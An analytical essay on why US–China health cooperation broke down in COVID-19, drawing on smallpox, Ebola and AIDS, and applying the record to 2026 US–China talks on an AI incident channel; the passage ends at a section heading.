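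The United States and China nearly lost their formal framework for joint research. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and their successors renewed it about every five years. It set terms for projects between government agencies, but most university scientists could work together without it. Some Republicans in Congress wanted to let it expire in 2023, arguing that it helped China's military. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, then let it lapse in August 2024 while talks continued. That December the two governments renewed it until August 2029, but limited it to basic research and added rules on researchers' safety and data sharing. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

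Restrictions on data have continued despite the renewal. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases, which hold sensitive information such as patients' genomes. NIH cited national security, as China has when restricting exports of its citizens' genetic data.

### Did scientists cooperate while governments did not?

Collaboration mostly survived in research on treating the disease and understanding its spread. Scientists published their results openly and wrote many more joint papers while their governments traded accusations. Fry and colleagues see this as a challenge to popular accounts of Chinese scientists withholding information. But their evidence covers only published work, and Chinese scientists could not publish everything they knew.

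The claim that collaboration survived is much weaker for research on the origin of the virus, where scientists depended on evidence that only the Chinese government could release. Even the genome is a mixed example, because Zhang and Holmes shared it without official approval and Zhang took most of the risk. The sequence came out within a week of its completion because scientists were friends, but such friendships could not give foreign researchers access to a Wuhan laboratory or restore a cancelled grant.

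## How had rival powers cooperated against disease before?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet health officials worked together to help wipe out smallpox, which is still the only human disease anyone has eradicated. In 2014 the United States and China both sent soldiers and medical staff to West Africa to fight Ebola. People who hope for more cooperation now look to both cases. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on the smallpox campaign for ways the United States and China could work together.

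### The Soviet proposal

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. But it was unusually easy to target because animals did not carry it, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and a vaccine had existed since 1796.

WHO's director-general proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1953. The United States thought it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had walked out of WHO, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*. The Soviet Union returned for the 1958 World Health Assembly in Minneapolis, where its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed the campaign again. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. It offered 25 million doses annually of its freeze-dried vaccine, which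 could survive tropical heat.

The Assembly agreed, but almost nothing happened for years. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, explains that the United States was backing a rival WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviets had no role. The smallpox programme got $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for much of the developing world.

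President Lyndon Johnson changed American policy in May 1965, when he promised to help end smallpox by 1975. The malaria campaign was failing by then, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Fighting smallpox was a cheap way to repair that reputation. Johnson's officials told foreign audiences that the programme was above Cold War rivalry, and told anti-communists at home that disease bred communism.

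Despite the promise, the United States joined France in trying to cap WHO's budget in 1966, when the organization asked for $2.4 million a year for smallpox. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60, thanks to developing countries, as the campaign's director recalls in Henderson and Klepac's *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013). WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail, and according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* he wanted an American in charge so that Americans would get the blame.

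### How the campaign worked

The American was Donald Henderson of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which kept paying his salary while he worked for WHO. The Soviets had wanted a Russian for the job. When Henderson nervously asked the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, to keep supplying vaccine, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had checked him out, thought him honest and would support him fully.

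The intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine directly to countries with the disease, and the United States gave 190 million, mostly in West and Central Africa. The Soviets also supplied 298 million of the 465 million doses in a pool run by WHO, while the Americans supplied 2.4 million.

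The United States contributed more of the money and more than 100 technical staff. Manela puts the programme's total cost at $98 million. About a third came from WHO and other international bodies, to which the United States was the largest donor, and Washington paid another $25 million directly. CSIS, which counts differently, puts American spending at $32 million. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year to keep smallpox out, so it could recover that $32 million within about two years of ending vaccination at home.

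Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested the vaccine, and Henderson recalls that perhaps 80 per cent or more of what countries meant to use in 1967 was seriously substandard. Some of it came from the Soviet Union. Henderson raised this privately with Moscow and told his colleagues not to discuss it in public. By 1973 all the vaccine met the required standard.

Countries where smallpox was endemic (constantly present) did most of the work, with more than 150,000 local health workers. WHO had originally planned to vaccinate nearly everyone, but teams learned instead to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it. In India, reports of cases arrived too late because each office delayed passing them up, so 130,000 health workers searched village by village and eventually house by house. They found India's last case little more than 18 months after the first search. Some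 vaccinators used force on people who refused, including in night raids.

The number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 in 1967 to 5 in 1973. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

Manela argues that WHO was essential because each superpower could give it credit that neither would have given the other. He also thinks it helped that top politicians lost interest after approving the programme, which left officials like Henderson and Venediktov to settle problems themselves. But he suspects that Henderson's memoirs make the relationship sound smoother than it was.

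### The secret weapon

The Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon while it was giving away vaccine. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates Moscow's decision to set up a large biological weapons programme to about November 1969, when President Nixon ended the American one.

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, infecting ten people and killing three. The first person infected was a fisheries technician who had just sailed across the sea on a research ship. Soviet health officials guessed that she had caught it in a port from a case imported from Afghanistan. They did not know that the defence ministry tested biological weapons on a nearby island. Foreigners learned of the outbreak only decades later, when Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) published an official account in *Release of a Secret Soviet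 Smallpox Report*. One American scientist's analysis suggests that the wind carried the virus from an open-air weapons test to the ship, though the evidence is circumstantial.

The Soviet smallpox weapon shows that working together on eradication did not make rivals trustworthy. The campaign could succeed without much trust because outsiders could check what mattered to it. A laboratory in Canada could test a batch of vaccine, and a team in Somalia could look for people with rashes, without anyone needing to inspect a Soviet military site. Eradication may have made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and their populations gradually lost immunity. By 1984 only two laboratories still held the virus with WHO's approval, and one was in Moscow.

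### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,300. Researchers later traced the first case to the end of 2013. Guinea confirmed the outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August.

On 18 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which urged governments to send help and to lift travel bans on the three countries. Cases were doubling every three weeks, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response* (2014), and a health worker told the Council by video that people were begging for their lives at the gates of his treatment centre. The American representative counted 130 co-sponsors that day, a record, and The Global Observatory later put the number at 134. But within weeks Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to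 people from the affected countries.

The United States led the Ebola response in Liberia. It deployed 2,800 troops and seven mobile laboratories, built or paid for 15 treatment units in the region, and trained more than 1,500 health workers in Liberia, according to the White House's *Progress in Our Ebola Response at Home and Abroad* (2015). In 2014 it gave $1.8 billion, almost half of the world's humanitarian funding for the epidemic.

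China sent much less money but moved early. Huang (2017), in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, notes that China sent 115 disease experts in August, when many Western aid groups were pulling their staff out. Its mobile laboratory in Sierra Leone could give a result within four hours and tested 1,635 suspected cases in its first six weeks, about half of which were positive. In November China opened a 100-bed treatment unit in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, and staffed it with its own doctors and soldiers. The unit had treated 77 patients by March 2015, according to Xu, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *The Chinese Ebola Diagnostic and Treatment Center in Liberia*.

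Beijing announced $123 million in aid, although the UN recorded only $47 million from China in 2014. That figure leaves out Chinese staff and some donated equipment. President Obama complained that China was not paying enough.

The Americans and Chinese mostly worked side by side on separate projects. According to slides published on pairault.fr, Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, went to Beijing to ask China to join the effort, and France led in Guinea, Britain in Sierra Leone and the United States in Liberia. American soldiers attended the opening of the Chinese unit in Monrovia, where Medical Xpress (2014) pictured a Chinese soldier helping an American to wash his hands. Both countries wanted to look generous in Africa, and patients gained from the competition. They would have gained more if help had come sooner, because Liberia's epidemic had passed its peak before most of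 the foreign treatment units opened.

### US–China health ties before COVID-19

The United States and China had worked more closely on health since SARS. After China's cover-up in 2003, the US government began a multi-year partnership with the Chinese health ministry to strengthen China's defences against outbreaks. When a new bird flu, H7N9, appeared in 2013, China shared the virus with the US CDC within weeks. In June 2015, after Ebola, the two health departments signed an agreement to share information on emerging diseases, as Dong (2015) reported in *China, US increase teamwork in Ebola fight*. Both countries also helped the African Union set up its own disease-control agency.

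These ties weakened before the pandemic. Think Global Health dates the decline to 2018, after China began withholding samples of H7N9 bird flu. The United States also reduced its presence in China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since Trump took office. The lost posts included that of an American who trained epidemiologists inside China's disease-control agency until July 2019.

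The US CDC denied that losing this adviser had delayed it in learning of the Wuhan outbreak. That may be true of the first few days, since even the head of the Chinese agency learned of it late. The loss probably mattered more in January and February, when Americans were trying to get into Wuhan and colleagues who already worked with the Chinese investigators could have helped.

### The failures people forget

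The smallpox campaign has become the standard example of cooperation between rivals partly because it succeeded, and anyone who judged international health campaigns by it alone would badly overestimate their chances. The malaria campaign was far larger and cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, but mosquitoes developed resistance to the insecticide DDT and the campaign never came close to eradicating the disease.

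AIDS is a closer parallel to COVID-19. In 1983, a few years after the United States and the Soviet Union celebrated the end of smallpox, an Indian newspaper with ties to the KGB printed an anonymous letter claiming that American scientists had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick. Chinese officials would link the same army site to COVID-19 in 2020. Soviet media took up the AIDS story in 1985 and spread it around the world. American officials refused to work with Soviet scientists on AIDS while this continued, and Moscow largely dropped the story in late 1987.

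### How COVID-19 differed

| | Smallpox, 1958–80 | Ebola, 2014–15 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a rival the suspected source? | No, since the Soviet weapon was secret | No | Yes |
| Did the disease hit the great powers at home? | Only through imported cases | Four diagnoses in the United States, none in China | Yes, severely |
| Were supplies scarce? | Good vaccine was at first, but not in the Soviet Union | In West Africa, but not in the donor countries | Almost everywhere |
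| Did channels already exist? | Yes, through WHO | Yes, through WHO and directly | Yes, but weakened |
| Could rivals share the credit? | Yes, through WHO | Yes, each for its own projects | Rarely |

Cooperation was harder during COVID-19 than in these three cases in nearly every respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Some of the other episodes help to separate the effects of these differences.

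Rivals can cooperate even when one of them is responsible for an outbreak. The United States helped China with SARS even after China had covered it up. But SARS killed nobody in the United States, so American leaders had no failure of their own to explain. COVID-19 killed at least 1.1 million people there and 1.4 million in China, by Think Global Health's count in 2023. The AIDS story suggests that even a false accusation can stop joint work.

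The clearest difference between COVID-19 and these earlier efforts was scarcity. In March 2020, a government that sent masks abroad had fewer for its own nurses. Smallpox vaccine, by contrast, cost one or two cents a dose, and the Soviet Union could make plenty of it after protecting its own people. The American soldiers who built treatment units in Liberia did not take beds from patients in the United States.

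Existing channels probably mattered less than their defenders hope. The Americans and Soviets both sat in the World Health Assembly from 1958 to 1965 but did almost nothing about smallpox together, even though neither blamed the other for the disease, neither had many cases at home, and the Soviets were already offering vaccine. The main obstacle was that Moscow would get the credit for a smallpox campaign that competed with Washington's campaign against malaria. The two countries made progress once the malaria campaign faltered and President Johnson wanted a success to claim.

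In Think Global Health, the legal scholar David Fidler argues that great powers cooperated on health when health had little to do with their rivalry. This fits Ebola well but smallpox less well, because the superpowers joined the smallpox campaign partly to compete for influence in poorer countries. Rivalry could help as long as each side gained by giving more. In 2020 China tried to win friends by sending masks, but the US military secretly campaigned against Chinese aid instead of trying to outdo it.

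## Which explanation of the breakdown fits the evidence best?

Scholars of international relations have offered five main explanations for the breakdown, and each conflicts with some events of 2020. Comparing events within the pandemic is a more useful way to test them than comparing COVID-19 with smallpox and Ebola, which differed from it in too many ways to isolate a cause. If rivalry caused the breakdown, for example, governments that were not rivals should have helped each other.

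### Great-power rivalry

Realists, who see world politics mainly as a competition for power, argue that each state has to protect itself because there is no world government. It therefore cares about its rivals' gains from a deal as well as its own. The political scientist Joseph Grieco called this a concern for relative gains. Suppose a joint plan would save the United States $30 billion and China $50 billion. Both would be better off, but an American official who expects a conflict with China might still refuse because China would gain $20 billion more.

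Daniel Drezner argues in *The Song Remains the Same* (2020) that governments cooperated so little partly because, before the pandemic, power was gradually concentrating in two countries and domestic interests in the great powers were turning against openness.

Rivalry between the United States and China does not seem to be the main cause of the breakdown, because allies also failed to cooperate. France seized masks on their way to Spain and Italy, and the Trump administration asked 3M to stop supplying Canada. Rivalry does fit the failure of the United States and China to cooperate in the Security Council and over the source of the virus. The United States also blocked new IMF reserves in 2020, partly because China and Iran would have received some of them, which is the best example of concern for relative gains.

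Rivals also cooperated at times. China took part in the G20's debt suspension, and Fry and colleagues found that Chinese and American scientists remained at the centre of coronavirus research. Rivalry therefore explains the public quarrels much better than it explains the hoarding.

### A missing leader

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Depression of the 1930s was so deep because no country would stabilise the world economy by continuing to buy other countries' goods, lending during the slump and supplying cash in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States could have but would not. Later scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant state may gain enough from a public good to pay most of the cost itself, and that others may then contribute too.

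American spending on HIV/AIDS fits the theory well. According to Busby, the United States has spent more than $90 billion on the disease worldwide since 2003 and has recently provided over 70 per cent of donor funding. The Obama administration also announced $1 billion for Ebola after WHO declared an emergency in 2014, but the United States was much less generous in 2020. WHO asked for $675 million to fight COVID-19 in early February and had reportedly received only $1.2 million a month later. By 20 April it had $377 million, including $30 million from the United States.

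Central banks coordinated within days, which supports Kindleberger's theory even though the White House showed little interest in leading. In *Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?*, Carla Norrlöf argues that the United States failed to lead on health but did lead on money, where the Federal Reserve acted as the world's lender of last resort. That was one of the jobs Kindleberger listed for a leader. The Federal Reserve's swap lines therefore contradict only the broader claim that the United States had stopped leading altogether.

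The theory still does not explain why the same country led in one field and not the other. Cost is probably part of the answer, since swap lines cost the United States little. The Federal Reserve could also open them without the president's approval. Masks were harder to provide, because American hospitals were short of them in March 2020 and even a willing leader would have had few to give away.

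### Domestic politics and populist leaders

Busby puts most of the blame on Trump personally. He argues that neither rivalry nor different political systems can fully explain the failure in 2020, because neither stopped the Americans and Soviets from eradicating smallpox. Trump had long believed that other countries were cheating the United States, which made him unusually concerned with relative gains and quick results. Busby also notes that about 100 former American officials and scholars signed a letter in April 2020 urging the United States and China to work together, and that about 100 Chinese scholars published a similar one. Many experts on both sides evidently thought cooperation was still possible.

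President Biden's decisions to rejoin WHO and support new IMF reserves are further evidence that it mattered who was president. But populism, which claims to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite, cannot explain the export bans. Germany under Angela Merkel and France under Emmanuel Macron both restricted mask exports, and neither leader was a populist. In November 2021, Biden himself barred most travellers from southern Africa within days of the first reports of Omicron, against WHO's advice.

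Domestic politics explains more of the breakdown if it includes the ordinary pressure on any leader to protect the population. Kenwick and Simmons (2020) argue in *Pandemic Response as Border Politics* that public opinion influences border closures, which governments have used against epidemics for centuries without clear scientific agreement that they work. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of game theory in healthcare, suggests that states may hoard medical supplies when the political rewards at home outweigh the benefit to the world.

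This broader explanation covers moderate governments as well as populist ones, but it predicts more trade restrictions than there were. Every government faces pressure at home, yet many took no trade measures. Hoekman and colleagues found that countries with slow purchasing procedures restricted more exports, which may explain some of the difference.

### Weak institutions and ordinary non-compliance

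The political scientist Tana Johnson argues in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* (2020) that governments behaved much as they usually do. She counts about 80 countries that restricted exports of medical supplies and about 160 that banned foreign travellers. Her explanation covers so many countries that it has an advantage over one that focuses on Trump or Xi.

Part of her argument is about how governments design international organizations. If members can easily control an agency, powerful ones can punish it when they disagree with each other, as the United States did by cutting WHO's funding. If members cannot control it, they complain that it is unaccountable and look for alternatives. Critics also blame WHO whatever it does. If it is cautious, they say it let people die, and if a strong warning prevents deaths, they say it overreacted.

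Johnson also uses the prisoner's dilemma, which describes the export bans. In that game, governments have a reason to cooperate only while they expect to keep dealing with each other. She thinks years of populism, financial crises and American fatigue with leading had weakened that expectation before the virus appeared.

The main problem with blaming weak international rules is that governments behaved differently under the same rules. South Africa reported Omicron promptly, while Chinese officials had withheld much of what they knew about the original outbreak. The EU's trade rules were much stricter than the WTO's, but at first they did not stop Germany from restricting mask exports to Italy. The United States and China cooperated better over SARS in 2003, when the International Health Regulations were weaker than in 2020.

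Weak rules made it easier for governments to act alone in 2020, but governments had kept the rules weak because they wanted that freedom. After SARS, WHO's staff drafted regulations that would have made its improvised powers permanent. Johnson writes that Brazil, Canada, China, India, Russia and other members kept the text from giving WHO real power over governments that did not comply.

### Three kinds of global public good

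Some tasks are harder to share than others, whoever is in charge. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes global public goods by how countries' efforts combine:

- **Best-shot:** the largest single effort determines the result for everyone. An example from UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024), a chapter of the UN's Human Development Report, is deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for the whole planet.
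- **Weakest-link:** the smallest effort determines the result. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others.
- **Aggregate effort:** the efforts add up, as when countries cut greenhouse gas emissions.

Suppose three countries contribute 9, 5 and 1 units of effort. The table shows how much of the good the world gets and what happens if one country contributes one more unit.

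| Kind of good | Efforts of 9, 5 and 1 | The 9 rises to 10 | The 1 rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot, such as designing a vaccine | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Weakest-link, such as eradicating a disease | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Aggregate effort, such as stockpiling masks | 15 | 16 | 16 |

Before any vaccine had been approved, the economist Todd Sandler (2020) expected best-shot tasks to go better than weakest-link ones during the pandemic, and he was right. Scientists everywhere used the viral genome sequenced by a Shanghai laboratory, and a few companies developed effective vaccines within a year, but vaccinating the world took much longer.

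According to *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), the problem changes once a vaccine exists, because somebody has to make the doses and pay for those that go to poor countries. Suppose vaccinating a poor country costs $10 billion and would save each of two rich countries $6 billion by preventing new variants. Neither will pay alone, because it would lose $4 billion, even though together they would save $12 billion. Each also hopes the other will pay most of it. The problem gets harder as more countries need help and as more are able to provide it.

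### Why weakest-link tasks go wrong

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that the whole effort to contain COVID-19 was a weakest-link problem. They illustrate it with a laboratory game in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 7, representing how strictly a country controls the virus. A player earns 60, plus 20 times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 times their own number. If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only 10, while choosing 1 guarantees 70.

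Nobody gains by cheating in this game when everyone else cooperates, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Busby likewise thinks governments in a pandemic will cooperate if they trust the others to do so. Yet when groups play the game repeatedly in a laboratory, the lowest number chosen quickly falls close to 1.

The reason is probably fear of other people's mistakes. Suppose a player has seven partners, each of whom chooses 7 with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise chooses 1. The chance that all seven choose 7 is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Choosing 7 then earns

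0.478 × 130 + 0.522 × 10 ≈ 67

on average, less than the guaranteed 70. With only one partner, it would earn 118. Cooperation among many countries can therefore collapse even if each of them is fairly reliable.

This model fits eradication well but containment less well. The Marshall Islands kept the virus out for more than two years while it spread almost everywhere else, which could not have happened if the weakest country's effort determined everyone's safety. Caparrós and Finus acknowledge that groups in laboratory experiments do much better when players can exclude others, and they compare this to restricting travel. But they doubt that travel restrictions can work for long in such a connected world.

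### Why masks were different again

A shared stockpile of masks would be an aggregate-effort good, since its size would depend on the sum of countries' contributions. But each mask protects only the person who gets it, so governments also had to agree on who would go without. This supports Welsh's view that distribution is the most important problem in preparing for pandemics, ahead of free riding. Poor countries, for example, gain little from early warnings if they cannot afford to act on them. Welsh also notes that not everyone accepted the popular slogan "No one is safe until everyone is safe." A government that had already bought enough vaccine for its own population had some reason to doubt it.

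She identifies two further problems. Governments may break a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and they may be unsure whether others are keeping theirs. Each problem needs a different remedy. The ozone agreements dealt with distribution through a fund that reimbursed developing countries for their compliance costs. American and Soviet arms treaties dealt with uncertainty through monitoring, and neither side would have wanted an agreement without it. The health regulations had no comparable fund, and WHO could not inspect a country without its consent.

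The structure of the problem explains why EU members, moderate governments and American allies all restricted supplies, and why sharing a genome was easier than sharing ventilators. It does not explain why the G7 could not issue a joint statement, since agreeing on a name for the disease would not have required any country to give up medical supplies.

### Was cooperation really worse than usual?

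Some scholars think talk of a breakdown is exaggerated. Their best evidence comes from Debre and Dijkstra (2021), who examined what 75 major organizations did between March and June 2020 in *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*. They found that 18 took on new tasks or created new policy tools, 35 used the tools they already had, and 22 did nothing or only issued statements. Organizations with more staff were more likely to expand their work. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Debre and Dijkstra called the geopolitical explanation "overrated" and said that COVID-19 had reinvigorated multilateralism.

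Earlier outbreaks also make 2020 look less exceptional. Busby points out that poorer countries struggled to get vaccines during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, and that many governments banned travel then and during Ebola. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 about a month after learning of the outbreak, much faster than it had over Ebola in West Africa. Drezner notes that countries fighting the First World War suppressed news of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

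However, Debre and Dijkstra measured how active organizations were and say they did not measure whether that activity worked. They gave the EU the highest score for a period in which it took two months to get its first stockpiled masks to Italy. They counted the WTO among the 35 organizations using existing tools, although it offered little beyond trade statistics and a joint statement with the IMF. Their sample also includes regional bodies such as the Southern African Development Community, to which neither the United States nor China belongs, so rivalry between the two countries was less likely to hinder cooperation there.

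Cooperation between the great powers was clearly worse than in 2014. The Security Council passed its Ebola resolution six weeks after WHO declared an emergency, but took five months to pass one on COVID-19. The United States had led the response in Liberia, whereas in 2020 it stopped funding WHO. The sceptics are right that most international organizations kept working and that governments had often hoarded supplies and closed borders before, but their evidence does not show that relations between the United States and China, or the sharing of scarce supplies, were no worse than usual.

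### Which combination works best?

Scarcity and domestic pressure together explain the widest range of events. They explain why very different governments banned mask exports and bought vaccines early, and they account for much of the easing of restrictions once supplies grew. Fear of infection put similar pressure on leaders to close borders. Weak international rules allowed all this, but the early export bans inside the EU suggest that stricter rules alone would not have prevented it.

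Scarcity cannot explain the failures that governments could have avoided with few resources, such as the missing G7 statement and the delay in the Security Council. In both cases the United States wanted a text that blamed China. The quarrel over WHO was also partly about whether it had helped China hide its mistakes. Rivalry and failures at home, which encouraged governments to blame each other, therefore explain these three disputes better than scarcity does. Debt relief and swap lines did not require anyone to say who was responsible for the pandemic, and both went ahead in the same spring. The dispute over IMF reserves fits this pattern less well because it was about who would receive the money.

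It remains unclear how much the breakdown depended on Trump and Xi personally. Biden reversed several of Trump's decisions, but he took office when vaccines were already available and had no record on the early outbreak to defend. Busby warns that China's political system is too opaque for outsiders to tell which course Xi thought would benefit him most. Rivalry, populism and American reluctance to lead had all grown in the years before 2020, so one pandemic is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

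None of the five explanations accounts well for governments' failure to prepare in February 2020. Ordering masks and fixing faulty tests would have served even a selfish government, and much of that work required no foreign cooperation. Johnson's point about short-term thinking helps a little, since preparations cost money immediately and their benefit was uncertain. But many governments, including some with excellent scientific advice, seem to have simply misjudged the danger.

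## What does the record imply for US–China cooperation on AI risk?

In 2026 the United States and China began discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) without waiting for a disaster. They agreed to hold talks and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but by early December neither government appeared to have published any rules for using it. In 2020 the two countries traded accusations despite having common rules, working contacts and a shared danger, and they could easily do the same in an AI emergency.

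### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also discuss a protocol for keeping powerful AI models away from non-state groups, probably starting within four to eight weeks. Both governments promised "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by it.

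The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of US–China trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). One risk Bessent had in mind was runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision.

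A near miss may have made the talks more urgent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report from 18 September about the American war with Iran. That spring, a US military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. Neither government has linked this episode to the AI talks, and Huxiu infers a connection mainly from the dates.

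The two governments announced the dialogue and the AI incident channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. But Chinese officials wrote "AI" in their version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes beside the American one. In 2020 the G7 foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because they disagreed over what to call the coronavirus. This time each government published its own text, so they could disagree about the name and still announce a deal.

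Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent's reported remarks include no way to check compliance and no news of the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which is a very broad term.

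Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle. The G20 is unlikely to do much about AI. The United States has cut back the summit's agenda, as Patrick reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026), and has asked the group not to govern the technology.

### What the agreement leaves open

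The September announcements did not define an AI incident, name the officials who would answer the hotline, or explain what a government should do after an alert. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagreed about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, because China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. Bessent was leading the American side, but no Chinese agency had clearly taken responsibility for the hotline.

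Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the November US–China AI dialogue. The agenda included a shared definition of major risk, a list of reportable events, a deadline for reporting them and some consequence for governments that fail to report. The International Health Regulations (IHR) settle roughly the same matters for disease, except the consequence for failing to report. The table compares the IHR with the new channel and with Karson and Koh's proposal.

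| | IHR | AI incident channel, as announced | Karson and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should a country report? | Any event that meets two of four tests | Not defined | A sudden AI failure or misuse that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| How fast? | Within 24 hours of assessing it | Not stated | Faster than existing hotlines allow |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes, but without penalties | Not stated | No |
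| Who takes the call? | WHO | Not stated | The State Department and China's foreign ministry, with help from technical agencies |

The two governments also disagree about where a bilateral deal should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A direct line between the two governments is compatible with both positions, which may be one reason they could agree on it.

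The two countries have continued to compete over AI. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda of the AI talks, and China attended despite the accusations. The two sides have so far kept AI safety separate from these disputes, but they have not had to do so during an emergency.

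### What carries over from the pandemic

A duty to report does little good if the government doesn't know what has happened. In Wuhan, local officials kept information about cases from Beijing. With AI, the first people to know about an incident will often work for a private company. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), points out that companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. So even if Washington wanted to be honest with Beijing, it might not know about an incident for days.

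Governments also report less if they expect punishment, as the inequality for a country hiding an outbreak showed. A country that admits to an AI accident might face new chip controls, or a ban on its models in the other country's market. The Omicron travel bans suggest that punishment could also discourage monitoring, since a laboratory that barely monitors its AI agents has few incidents to disclose, just as a country that does not sequence viruses has no variants to report.

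In 2020 cooperation was easiest when governments had to give up little, as with central banks' swap lines and the sharing of the viral genome. Warning another country about a faulty AI system also requires giving up little, although it may reveal a software flaw that a spy agency wanted to keep secret. Chips are more like masks, since a country that sells them has fewer left. But the dispute over masks eased when factories made more of them. The United States withholds advanced chips mainly to protect its lead, so more production would not end the dispute over chips.

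*Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), argues that the United States and China need to talk regularly before an emergency. The record partly supports this. Central banks acted quickly in 2020 because their swap lines already existed, but the Americans and Soviets met for years at the World Health Assembly before they worked together on smallpox.

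A rival might be able to check an AI warning as easily as a batch of smallpox vaccine. If American officials report that an AI agent is entering hospital computers through a particular program, Chinese engineers can look for it there. The Shenzhen pledge on military decisions is much harder to verify, because the wreckage of a target doesn't show whether a person approved the strike.

The two governments are also holding their AI dialogue within their trade negotiations. This gives it powerful sponsors and regular meetings, but makes it likely to suffer if the tariff truce breaks down. In early 2020 the trade deal kept Trump polite about China but did not get the United States the patient data it needed.

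### When an agent breaks into hospitals

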